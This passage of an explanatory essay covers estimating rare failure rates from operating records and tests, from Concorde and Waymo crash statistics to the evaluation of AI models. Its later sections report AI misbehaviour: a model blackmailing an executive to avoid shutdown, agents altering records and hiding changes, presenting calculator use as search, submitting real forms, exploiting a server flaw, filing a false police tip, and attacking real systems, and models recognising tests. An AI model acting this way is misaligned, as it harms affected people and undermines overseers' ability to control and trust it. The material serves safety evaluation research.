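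A collection of accident reports leaves out both the extrapolations that were sound and those that were wrong but did no visible harm. Nobody knows how many of either there are, so the true failure rate could be much lower or much higher than an estimate based on the famous cases.

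## Operating records of aircraft and driverless cars

Unlike a collection of accident reports, an operating record includes the trips on which nothing went wrong. It also comes from the deployment conditions themselves, so nobody has to guess how often a child runs into the road or a bird flies into an engine. No test before deployment has this advantage. However, passengers and bystanders bear the risk while the evidence accumulates, and it accumulates slowly if accidents are rare.

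### Concorde's clean record

Concorde, the supersonic airliner, carried passengers from January 1976 without a fatal accident until 25 July 2000, when one crashed just after leaving Paris and killed 113 people. The fleet had made roughly 90,000 flights, so that one crash raised its fatal accident rate from zero to about 11 per million flights, among the worst of any jet airliner. Most modern jets had a rate of around one per million or lower.

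The clean record had never shown that Concorde was safer than other airliners. By the 3/n bound, 90,000 flights without a fatal accident show only that the rate is below 33 per million, three times the rate calculated after the crash. The crash by itself did not prove much either, because with one fatal accident in 90,000 flights, the 90% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 53 per million. An airliner with a true rate of one per million would have about a 9% chance of a fatal accident in that many flights. Boeing's 737 family makes several million flights a year, so a single crash hardly changes its rate.

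### How far a driverless car would have to drive

Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND research institute, how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are no more deadly than human drivers. In 2013, American road crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

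A car as dangerous as the average human driver would kill three people, on average, over that distance. Even a car 80% safer would have a 45% chance of at least one death, which would end the failure-free record.

Proving an improvement takes much longer. If h is the human death rate per mile and λ is the lower rate of the driverless cars, the distance required is

n = λ × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (h − λ)]²

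The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and the 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of succeeding if the cars really are that good. For cars that are 20% safer, the test requires about 11 billion miles, which would take the 100 cars about 500 years. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the driverless cars about 99. The test has to distinguish this difference of 25 from random variation of about 10. If testers accept a 50% chance of success, 5 billion miles are enough. For a 5% improvement, an 80% chance of success requires 215 billion miles.

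Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot prove by test-driving before release that driverless cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. A reduction in injuries is easier to prove, because reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths. Proving a 20% reduction in reported injuries would take 161 million miles of driving.

Since then, commercial services have driven that far, with members of the public in and around the cars. Waymo, the largest American operator, defends early deployment by citing another RAND study, which found that releasing cars slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting for much safer ones. But this argument depends on the developer already knowing that the cars are slightly safer, which is the hardest thing to prove.

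### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas. The table compares their crashes with those Waymo would expect from average human drivers over the same distance. The counts are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Reduction |
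|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

Three serious crashes is a small number, but chance is a poor explanation for so large a difference. The 95% interval for three events extends to about nine, and even nine crashes would be an 85% reduction. According to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), Waymo describes its taxis as more than ten times safer than the average human driver. That is true of serious crashes, but for injuries of any severity the ratio is between five and six.

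Waymo's researchers calculated the human crash rate from police crash reports and official mileage estimates for the same areas. They included only passenger vehicles and left out freeways, where the taxis had driven few miles. Crashes are more common in dense districts, so they gave more weight to the human crash rate in the places where the taxis drive most. They also counted crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because an average crash involves 1.8 vehicles and comparing a fleet's crashed vehicles with the number of human crashes would make the fleet look nearly twice as bad as it is.

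Finally, they raised the human rate for injury crashes, because an estimated 32% of them are not reported to police. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

The method comes from peer-reviewed work. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) applied it to Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The longer record shows the same pattern, with 15 injury crashes of this type compared with 404 expected. The reduction for front-to-rear collisions is only 48%. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all the companies that report to the federal government. It does not use mileage figures, so it cannot give crash rates, but its results are consistent with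 this pattern.

### Criticism and replies

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, independently compared Waymo's driverless taxis with human drivers for 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that over about 50 million driverless miles, the taxis had 64 crashes that a person would normally report to the police, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. They had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, close to Waymo's own figure. In San Francisco, however, they had only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile, and in Austin, where they had driven little, the rate was 4% higher than for people.

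The institute's researchers had to judge which crashes a reasonable person would have reported, and they counted 22% of 736 crashes by several companies' cars. A stricter or looser judgement would change the 68% reduction. Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers* also objects that so few crashes cannot be compared with the 24 million that human drivers had across the country. This second objection is mistaken because, as Waymo replies, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the smaller group, and including more human crashes would not reduce it. With 64 crashes in that group, and allowing only for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere between about 60% and 76%.

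Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, raises better objections. Half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits below 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and slow crashes do less harm. Waymo partly corrects for this by weighting by district. But the official mileage data give only annual averages, so it cannot adjust for time of day.

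Jacobs also points out that the average human driver is sometimes drunk, tired or distracted. Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober drivers cover, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims that at least compares the taxis with newer human-driven cars. Across 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than those cars and 92% fewer than all cars. Better brakes and safety features therefore explain little of the difference, though drunk driving may explain more. The average driver is the right comparison for estimating the taxis' effect on a city's casualties, but not for a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a sober professional driver.

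Critics have also suggested that the taxis injure fewer people because they sometimes travel empty. Waymo has a convincing reply. It counts injuries to anyone in a crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars. Airbags also deploy in an empty taxi, and the reduction in airbag crashes is as large as the reduction in injuries.

A 2026 report from Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans concluded that Waymo's rate of crashes causing death or serious injury was 1.5 times that of New York's for-hire drivers. The researchers have retracted their analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data, according to Gothamist's *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers*. Andrew Miller (2026), in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, replied to the report that a single crash in San Francisco made up a third of the statistical case. In that crash, a Tesla travelling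 at 98 miles per hour hit a line of cars at a red light and killed someone, and the car it struck bumped an empty Waymo. Chen and Shladover (2024) compared driverless Waymo and Cruise cars with Uber drivers in San Francisco, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*. But Waymo says that no public data on taxi and ride-hailing drivers allow a comparison across a wide range of crash outcomes.

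None of this evidence covers other companies. They must report crashes but not mileage, and IIHS considers the federal system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion.

### Why the record does not yet cover deaths

Waymo's cars have driven almost exactly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock required. But that figure applies only to a record without deaths. Waymo's method counts any crash in which its car is touched, regardless of fault, so the San Francisco crash counts. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million. Waymo says that it has not driven far enough for a statistical comparison of deaths.

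If the taxis' true death rate is 80% below the national rate, they would need to drive about 580 million miles to have a good chance of showing it. They drove roughly 100 million in the first half of 2026, and at that pace would reach a total of 580 million early in 2028. However, the fair comparison is with the death rate for human drivers on the same city streets, and if that is lower than the national rate, showing a difference would take longer.

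### Inferring severe accidents from milder ones

Milder events are more frequent, so their rates can be estimated from fewer miles. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reports that 6.1 million miles with trained operators on board were enough to detect moderate to large differences in the rate of minor collisions. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (2016), a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Peter Bishop proposes counting crashes instead of deaths. Seat belts and airbags stop most crashes from becoming fatal, and driverless cars will still have them.

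The added assumption is that the same share of crashes is fatal for driverless cars as for human drivers. Waymo's figures allow a similar check for serious crashes, those that involve a serious injury or death. About 5.7% of human drivers' injury crashes are serious. At that rate, about ten of Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have been serious, but only three were. Using the human rate therefore overestimated serious crashes by a factor of about three. It could underestimate them for a car that avoids minor collisions but occasionally fails to brake at all.

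Near-miss methods also use encounters without any contact. Engineers record how close each encounter came to a collision, for example in seconds before impact, and fit a curve to the closest ones. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 comes within a second of a collision, and one in 10,000 within half a second. If the trend continues to zero seconds, one in 100,000 will end in a crash. This is extrapolation again, and it assumes that crashes are simply the most extreme near misses. Late braking will produce near misses as well as crashes, but a car that cannot detect a certain kind of obstacle may hit one without any earlier near misses.

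French investigators counted 57 cases of burst or deflated tyres on Concorde before its fatal crash, and in six of them debris pierced a fuel tank. In the crash, a tyre burst, a tank ruptured and the leaking fuel caught fire. Six pierced tanks in 90,000 flights is one per 15,000 flights. To meet a rate of one fatal accident per million flights, no more than one pierced tank in 67 could end in disaster, and six safe landings were far too few to show that. The near misses gave much more information about the danger than the absence of deaths did.

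Aviation authorities use a similar inference when they decide how far from an airport a twin-engined airliner may fly. American guidance from the 1980s called for roughly one engine shutdown or fewer per 50,000 engine hours before such aircraft could fly routes up to three hours from an airport. At that rate, the chance of one engine failing and the other following within three hours is about 2.4 in a billion per flight hour:

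2 × (1/50,000) × 3 × (1/50,000) = 2.4 × 10⁻⁹

Shutdowns of a single engine are common enough to measure, but using their rate to calculate the chance of losing every engine assumes that the engines fail independently. In 1983 mechanics left the oil seals off all three engines of a Lockheed TriStar. All three failed over the sea near Miami, and the crew landed only because they restarted one. Airlines now try not to let the same mechanic work on both engines of a twin-engine aircraft during one maintenance visit.

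### Simulating dangerous encounters

Most driving is uneventful, so a simulator that reproduces ordinary traffic spends nearly all its time on situations that any car would handle. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained simulated drivers to behave normally most of the time and dangerously at moments when a crash is possible. They deleted the uneventful moments from the training data so the simulated drivers learned only from the critical ones. They also tested a real car on a track, surrounded by simulated traffic.

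To recover the true crash rate, the simulator gives each crash a weight:

weight = probability of the encounter in real traffic / probability in the simulator

If drivers cut in sharply in one encounter in 100,000, and the simulator makes them do so in one in ten, each resulting crash counts as 1/10,000 of a crash. Feng and colleagues found that this method produces an estimate 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary simulation. That speed-up would reduce 275 million miles to between 2,750 and 275,000 miles.

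The method also depends on the model of normal traffic being right about rare behaviour. If real drivers cut in three times as often as they do in the model, the estimated rate of the resulting crashes will be a third of the true rate, however long the simulation runs. And if the model leaves out a kind of encounter, such as a mattress falling from a lorry, the simulator will never produce it. Faster simulation saves computing time, but the missing facts about real traffic still have to come from the road.

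The car's sensors also need to be part of the test. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator that ran about 6,000 episodes with Autoware, an open-source driving program, and estimated 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 2,000 times the human rate. Its developers gave the program the exact positions of everything around it, so the result covers only how the program plans its movements, and mistakes in perception would add more crashes. Accelerated simulation can therefore provide strong evidence that a system is not ready, since a crash in a realistic encounter needs little statistical support, but much weaker evidence that a system is safe enough.

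### When an old record counts for a new system

Waymo's 271 million miles combine all its software and hardware releases, because dividing the record would leave too few crashes for each. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the overall effect on safety, but a certifier has to decide about the next release, which the record does not cover.

Engineers call a safety argument based on a system's past operating record "proven in use". ISO 26262, the international safety standard for vehicle electronics, allows this argument under certain conditions. For the most critical functions, the maker must show fewer than one incident per billion hours with 70% confidence, which requires 1.2 billion hours without an incident. A million cars driven for an hour a day would take more than three years to accumulate those hours. The maker must also show that it would have learned of any failures, and that changes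 to the design or its use do not affect safety. DO-178C, the main software standard for airliners, allows makers to claim credit for service history under similar conditions.

A long record can be worthless in a new setting. The makers of the Ariane 5 rocket reused guidance software that had worked on Ariane 4. The new rocket gained horizontal speed about five times faster, and on its first flight, in June 1996, a number related to that speed became too large to store in 16 bits. The backup computer ran the same software and had already failed in the same way. The rocket broke up about 40 seconds after ignition. The number had stayed within its limit on every successful Ariane 4 flight, so more such flights would not have revealed the fault. Waymo's record has a similar gap because its present cities have little snow.

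An operating record may not apply to a new version of a system. When Boeing fitted larger engines to the 737, it added software that could push the nose down on a signal from a single sensor. Decades of service by older 737s provided no evidence about that software. Two of the new aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

An old record can fairly count as evidence for unchanged parts that face the same loads and inputs as before. This is harder to establish for software, because a small edit can have large effects elsewhere. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, another mailing-list message, a researcher commenting on Kalra and Paddock describes work that extends conservative Bayesian inference to changes in a car or its use. The result still depends heavily on prior confidence.

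A large fleet can at least reveal some bad updates quickly. Waymo's taxis now drive about 550,000 miles a day. If the company installed a new release on 5% of its taxis, two weeks without an injury crash would rule out, with 95% confidence, an injury rate twice that of human drivers. Ruling out a death rate above that of human drivers with the same confidence would take 27 years without a death.

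## From tests of AI models to their behaviour in use

Waymo can put new software on a small part of its fleet and learn within two weeks whether it injures too many people. AI developers can also release a model gradually, but some of the failures they fear, such as the model giving useful help with a biological weapon, would be unacceptable even once, so they try to predict its behaviour from tests before release. Those tests differ from real use in three ways. Evaluators try only a sample of the prompts that users might send, they usually work in an artificial setting, and developers keep changing or replacing the model after the tests are over.

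### From sampled prompts to all prompts

Suppose evaluators send a model 10,000 prompts that fairly represent what users will ask, and see no failures. By the 3/n bound, the failure rate could still be 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300,000 failures in a billion uses.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to get more information out of each prompt. Most of them work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so a prompt that it refuses 999 times may get a harmful answer on the thousandth try. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a harmful answer the prompt's elicitation probability. Two prompts that both fail to get a harmful answer on a single try can have very different elicitation probabilities, and much of the danger comes from the few prompts where this probability is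 highest.

Evaluators can estimate this probability by sending the same prompt many times. They can use less computation by choosing one harmful sentence in advance and calculating how likely the model is to produce it, which doesn't require generating any text.

Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches. A test set of 1,000 prompts is large enough to estimate Q(100), but not Q(100,000). Jones and colleagues found that the most dangerous prompts roughly follow the curve

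−log Q(n) = A × n⁻ᵏ

They fit A and k to the ten highest probabilities in the test set, then extend the curve to larger n. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used for floods and other record events, gives the reason to expect such a curve. In large samples from many distributions, the highest values tend towards one of three patterns, and this curve follows from one of them.

For example, suppose that Q(100) is 10⁻⁴ and Q(1,000) is 10⁻³. Using ten times as many prompts has multiplied the size of the exponent by 0.75, from 4 to 3. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the size of the exponent will be 2.25 at 10,000 prompts and 1.69 at 100,000, so Q(100,000) will be about 10⁻¹·⁶⁹, or 2%. Evaluators who tried each of their 1,000 prompts once would probably have seen no failures, but they would forecast that a service with 100,000 prompts will receive one that causes a failure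 about once in 50 tries.

To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a Claude model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. But the average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so the other 28% of forecasts must have missed by an average factor of 3,000 or more.

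A simpler method fits a bell curve to the scores of all the prompts instead of only the worst. Its estimates were off by a factor of about 250 on average, and it underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. As with warhead margins, a curve that fits typical cases well can be badly wrong about the extreme ones.

The new method did better in another experiment, which used 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions that a business gives a model). The researchers asked the model multiple-choice questions in which one answer was a misaligned action, such as seeking power or resisting being switched off. The method's forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose that answer were wrong by an average of 5 percentage points. But Jones and colleagues warn that a model's answers to such questions may not match what it would do in an open-ended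 task.

A service can also be risky even if no single prompt is especially dangerous. If a million prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 63%.

Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts over a range of up to three powers of ten. They argue that forecasting for billions of prompts would take only slightly more extrapolation on their graph. But going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion is six powers of ten, twice the range they checked, and the graph cannot show whether the trend continues that far. The method also assumes that prompts in use come from the same distribution as those in the test. This may be roughly true of ordinary users, but someone who wants a harmful answer will keep the prompts that almost work and improve them, a case Jones and colleagues did not study.

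Other researchers try to measure rare failures directly instead of extrapolating to them. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses the same method as the driving simulator with dangerous drivers. The researchers sample answers from a deliberately less safe version of the model, in which harmful answers are common, and weight each answer by how likely the original model is to give it. This takes far fewer samples, but it estimates the risk for only one prompt at a time, so testers still have to know which prompts matter.

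In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a rare failure in steps. They score a model's answers to a random set of prompts, keep the tenth of the prompts with the worst answers, generate more prompts in the same region, and again keep the worst tenth. After four rounds they reach behaviour with a probability of 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000, although each round measures only a one-in-ten event. With as few as 200 tests, they estimated how often models produce extremely long answers, which waste computing power. But they build their prompts from fragments of words using a mathematical rule, and they warn that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour will occur in use.

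### Replaying real conversations

The best source of representative prompts is a developer's own records. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, now takes conversations that users had with an older model, removes the old model's last answer and has the new model write a replacement. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested this method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including forbidden sexual content and lying about the use of tools. For the latest release, GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions before looking at the results.

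OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the predicted rates were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5 across the releases. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the replays predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For the kinds of forbidden content that OpenAI also tests with deliberately difficult prompts, the replays predicted the direction of such changes correctly about 92% of the time, compared with about 54% for the difficult prompts, which is little better than chance.

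These percentages leave out cases in which little changed, and nobody knows before a release which those will be. Over all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the predictions for GPT-5.4 were no better on average than assuming that nothing would change. The replays did better where the rates changed, beating that assumption in 8 of 11 cases. This is useful, because a developer mainly needs warning of a change, but it is a more modest result than 92%.

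The worst prediction concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic and presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 messages, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They then replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, which removes any difference in what users asked. Most of the error remained, so it came from differences between the replay software and the real service. Without those differences, the largest error for any misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI has since changed the software.

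Another OpenAI model judged the answers, using the same instructions before and after release. If it overlooks a kind of misbehaviour, it will do so both times, so the prediction will seem accurate and none of these comparisons will show the error. Software testers face the same problem when a faulty oracle passes a wrong output. Williams and colleagues checked their judges, but they acknowledge that finding deception often depends on reading the tested model's written reasoning, which may not always reveal its intent.

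OpenAI does not expect replays to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, yet behaviour just under that rate could happen nearly 5,000 times in a billion messages. The study also left out business customers, programmers who connect to the model directly, and conversations with attached files.

Outsiders have no access to OpenAI's records, so Williams and colleagues also tried 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. This result is surprisingly good for such old conversations, and it suggests that independent evaluators could run a rough version of the same check.

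### From test settings to real ones

A test normally gives a model one try at a tidy question, whereas users repeat questions and word them differently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters with 544 easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When a model had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants, the same five averaged 85.8%, and the weakest model scored below 20%.

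Kelly and colleagues started from questions that at least one model had already failed, so the scores do not give the failure rate in everyday use. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers also involved looking at pictures. But the drop is direct evidence against the continuity assumption, since a correct answer to one question did not guarantee a correct answer to a very similar one. Small failure rates add up when a model works as an agent, taking many actions by itself. If a model has a 97% chance of getting each step right, independently of the other steps, it has only a 54% chance of completing 20 steps without a mistake.

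Good behaviour may also fail to carry over to unfamiliar situations. In 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 control of the email system at a fictional company, where messages revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Palat reports in *Did internet's 'evil AI' stories shape Claude’s blackmail behaviour?* that the model resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of relevant scenarios. Anthropic had mostly used ordinary chat to train the model to behave well, and this was not enough when the model could act for itself.

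Anthropic first suspected that its later training had encouraged the blackmail. According to Palat, it now thinks the blackmail came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, and that the later training made the behaviour neither worse nor better. Training Claude on examples of good behaviour did not solve the problem. Teaching it why the bad behaviour is wrong worked best, and Anthropic says its newer models no longer behave this way.

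A certifier still cannot take a good score on the blackmail tests as proof of how a model will behave in use. If a developer trains on cases like those in a test, the test becomes more calibration, a complaint Oreskes and colleagues made about models of natural systems. Evaluators therefore need situations that the developer did not train on. After Anthropic made progress on the blackmail tests, researchers writing on its alignment blog described four other kinds of misbehaviour, in which agents altered records, hid a change to a program, mislabelled a transcript and coached a person who was standing in for someone else.

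Real settings also contain obstacles that test designers did not think of. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal work. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, one model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. Either the copy failed to load or the model closed it, and the model then submitted the real form. Another was told to stop before the final submission, but it submitted the form several times because it expected one more confirmation page. A third found a flaw in a university's server and used it to finish a calculation after the public tool gave an error.

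Anthropic describes most of this as persistence, meaning that the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping, and considers the harm minimal. But each case depended on how a particular website responded, so evaluators who looked only at the model's answers to written prompts would have missed it.

The failures also took a long time to find. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while practising on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in and giving personal information but did not mention submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later. Until then, anyone counting failures would have recorded that session as a success. Anthropic has since cut off internet access for all its internal evaluations, which makes the tests safer but less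 like real use.

### When a model can recognise a test

Models can show signs of knowing that they are being tested. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every type of traditional evaluation as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The model also mentioned being evaluated without being asked, in 1.2% to 26.8% of its written reasoning in alignment evaluations, compared with 0.018% in real use.

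A model may behave better when it recognises a test, which weakens the link between test results and claims about use. In the worst case, it behaves perfectly in every test it recognises, so only the other tests count as evidence. If it recognises 98.9% of 10,000 failure-free tests, 110 are left, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.03% to 2.7%. If it recognises all of them, the tests put no upper bound on the failure rate, and running more of the same tests does not help.

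The real effect is probably smaller. A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works, or may not act on the thought. But evaluators cannot assume the effect is zero. Williams and colleagues found that thoughts about being tested influenced the model's decisions more often in alignment evaluations than in replayed conversations.

Replaying real conversations largely avoids the problem, since GPT-5.2 classified only 5.1% of the replays as tests. Agents are harder to test this way, because an unreleased model that acts on live systems could cause the harm that evaluators want to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used another model to imitate the responses of software tools in about 120,000 of OpenAI's internal programming sessions. At first, a judge model asked to pick the real session over the imitation chose the imitation only 11.6% of the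 time. When the imitating model had access to the original files and past tool responses, the judge chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed.

A mistaken belief about the setting can also make behaviour worse. In several cybersecurity evaluations, Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs, and that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. These models lacked the safeguards that Anthropic adds before release.

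It is hard to predict behaviour in ordinary use from these attacks. A model that attacks a target it believes is simulated might refuse to attack a real one. But Anthropic's assessment of the incidents found that Mythos 5 also did unusually badly on evaluations of related behaviour, such as recklessness and biased reasoning, so its false belief that the target was simulated is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

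### From the tested model to the next one

A new model can misbehave in ways that its predecessor did not. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, so tests of the previous model would not have revealed it. Williams and colleagues found that an automated search of replayed conversations would have detected it before release, but only because GPT-5.1 itself wrote the new answers. Familiar kinds of misbehaviour can also become more common. When OpenAI replayed its internal programming sessions, GPT-5.5 was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

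A model's behaviour may change even during a single release. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more within a release than from one release to the next, though the largest changes came with new releases. OpenAI adjusted its system prompts and other settings during that time, so it is unclear how much of the variation came from users.

A dangerous ability may also appear between one model and the next, and a test that records only success or failure gives little warning of it. Breaking into a company's network requires many steps, and on such a test a model that completes nearly all of them gets the same score as one that fails at the first. The score, like the output of a gate in a warhead, does not show how close the system was to a different result. Evaluators can learn more by counting the steps a model completes or by estimating its chance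 of success at each one, much as Jones and colleagues use a probability in place of the result of a single failed prompt.

Developers commonly begin by comparing a new model with older ones. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the industry association Frontier Model Forum, gives the example of a model that scores consistently lower on biology tests than one already considered safe to release. Such a comparison is close to interpolation, and it works well for models that are behind the leaders. Evaluators have no stronger model to compare with one that beats all its predecessors, so they have to test for particular skills that experts think an attacker lacks, or have people simulate a large part of an attack with and without the model's help.

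Many developers have also set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that would require stronger safeguards. (What happens when a model crosses one is a matter for their rules on halting deployment.) If they act only when a test shows that a model has reached the threshold, they may be too late, because the test may understate its ability and safeguards take time to build. A safety buffer is the distance between the threshold and a lower level at which the developer starts to act. It needs to satisfy

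buffer ≥ g × (t₁ + t₂) + U

where g is the rate at which ability grows, t₁ is the time between tests, t₂ is the time needed to prepare safeguards, and U is the largest amount by which a test might understate the model's ability.

Suppose the threshold is a score of 80 on some test, and scores rise by 5 points a month. The developer tests every two months, needs three months to prepare, and thinks the test scores could be 10 points too low. The buffer must then be at least 5 × 5 + 10 = 35 points, so preparation should start at a score of 45. If progress turns out to be twice as fast, the buffer needs to be 60 points, and if the developer waits for a score of 45, the model could cross the threshold before the safeguards are ready.

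So a buffer is only as reliable as the forecast of g. Past scores may be a poor guide to g, because a test stops measuring progress once models approach the top score. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers then usually write harder tests, which makes it difficult to follow one trend for long. It also discusses leading indicators that could give early warning of new abilities, and lists planned increases in model size as one factor in when developers should test.

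Forecasting too low is worse than forecasting too high, because a buffer that is too small leaves people exposed to a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, while one that is too large gives a developer some unnecessary work. This is a reason to set g well above the central forecast, as bridge designers do with loads. It is also a reason to measure U by having skilled people try hard to bring out a model's abilities, since a weak attempt can make a capable model look safe.

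### How far the comparison with warheads holds

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons. Critics of the comparison object that a warhead has one narrow military use, while AI has uses throughout the economy, develops quickly and is hard to detect. Hatz replies that such differences can make the comparison useful, because they show which nuclear policies would not work for AI. The reviewed works concern treaties, arms races and regulation, but the same reply applies to certification.

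Weapons laboratories are better placed to extrapolate than AI developers. A warhead has a fixed design and one main function, and its designers know the physical laws that govern it. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover an AI model's abilities after training rather than designing them to a specification. The curve that Jones and colleagues use describes how the worst cases grow with the number of prompts, but it does not explain why any particular prompt works. In the example of the weight on a spring, extrapolation was justified only with an explanation of the underlying behaviour.

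AI evaluators have a large advantage in testing. A typical warhead design had fewer than ten nuclear tests, while Williams and colleagues could examine over a million conversations. Evaluators can also repeat a test exactly or with one word changed.

AI developers can also check their predictions soon after release. Hopkins and Sharp find that aged warheads lack a record of such checks, but OpenAI already has the beginnings of one for its models, with 60 predicted rates of misbehaviour over three releases. Each new model is a different system, but developers can still use the record to judge how far to trust the method of prediction. Williams and colleagues suggest that developers publish their predictions when they release a model, which would let outsiders see the failures as well as the successes.

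However, this record covers failures common enough to count. For a catastrophe that might happen once in ten million conversations, AI developers have almost as little direct evidence as the weapons laboratories, and less theory to rely on. Cold weather may expose a fault in a warhead by chance, but AI developers also have to deal with people who deliberately try thousands of variations to find a failure.

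Finally, every copy of an AI model has the same faults, like the identical weapons in the National Academies' imaginary stockpile. A prompt that gets past one copy's safeguards will probably get past the others' too. The developer may be able to repair every copy within hours, which no weapons laboratory could do, but the repaired model then needs testing again.

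## Expert judgement, safety cases and outside review

Old test yields, X-ray images and simulations of a warhead cannot be converted into a common unit and added up, and neither can the tests and forecasts for an AI model, so somebody has to weigh the evidence and decide. The US weapons laboratories do this each year through expert judgement and rival reviews. Operators of nuclear plants and some AI developers write a safety case, which sets out their reasoning so that others can challenge it.

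### The yearly assessment of US warheads

When the United States stopped nuclear testing, the laboratory directors acknowledged that maintaining warheads by other means was a calculated risk and might not succeed. Miller recounts that they asked for safeguards, including a formal annual assessment.

The team responsible for a warhead first presents its evaluation to the director of its laboratory, who questions it in detail. The director also gets separate assessments from a team at the other design laboratory and from an internal red team. Miller calls these reviewers true peers, because they have done their own work on the relevant experiments and calculations and may interpret them differently.

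The directors of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia then each write to the Energy Secretary. According to the National Academies, they must state whether the stockpile is safe, reliable and effective, and whether nuclear testing needs to resume in the following year to keep it so.

Strategic Command, the military headquarters in charge of US nuclear forces, makes its own assessment. A separate panel of weapons experts examines the data and advises the commander on whether a nuclear test is needed to resolve a problem or make a risk tolerable. The commander also considers what the military needs each warhead to do. The commander's assessment and those of the three laboratory directors go to the President through the Secretaries of Energy and Defense.

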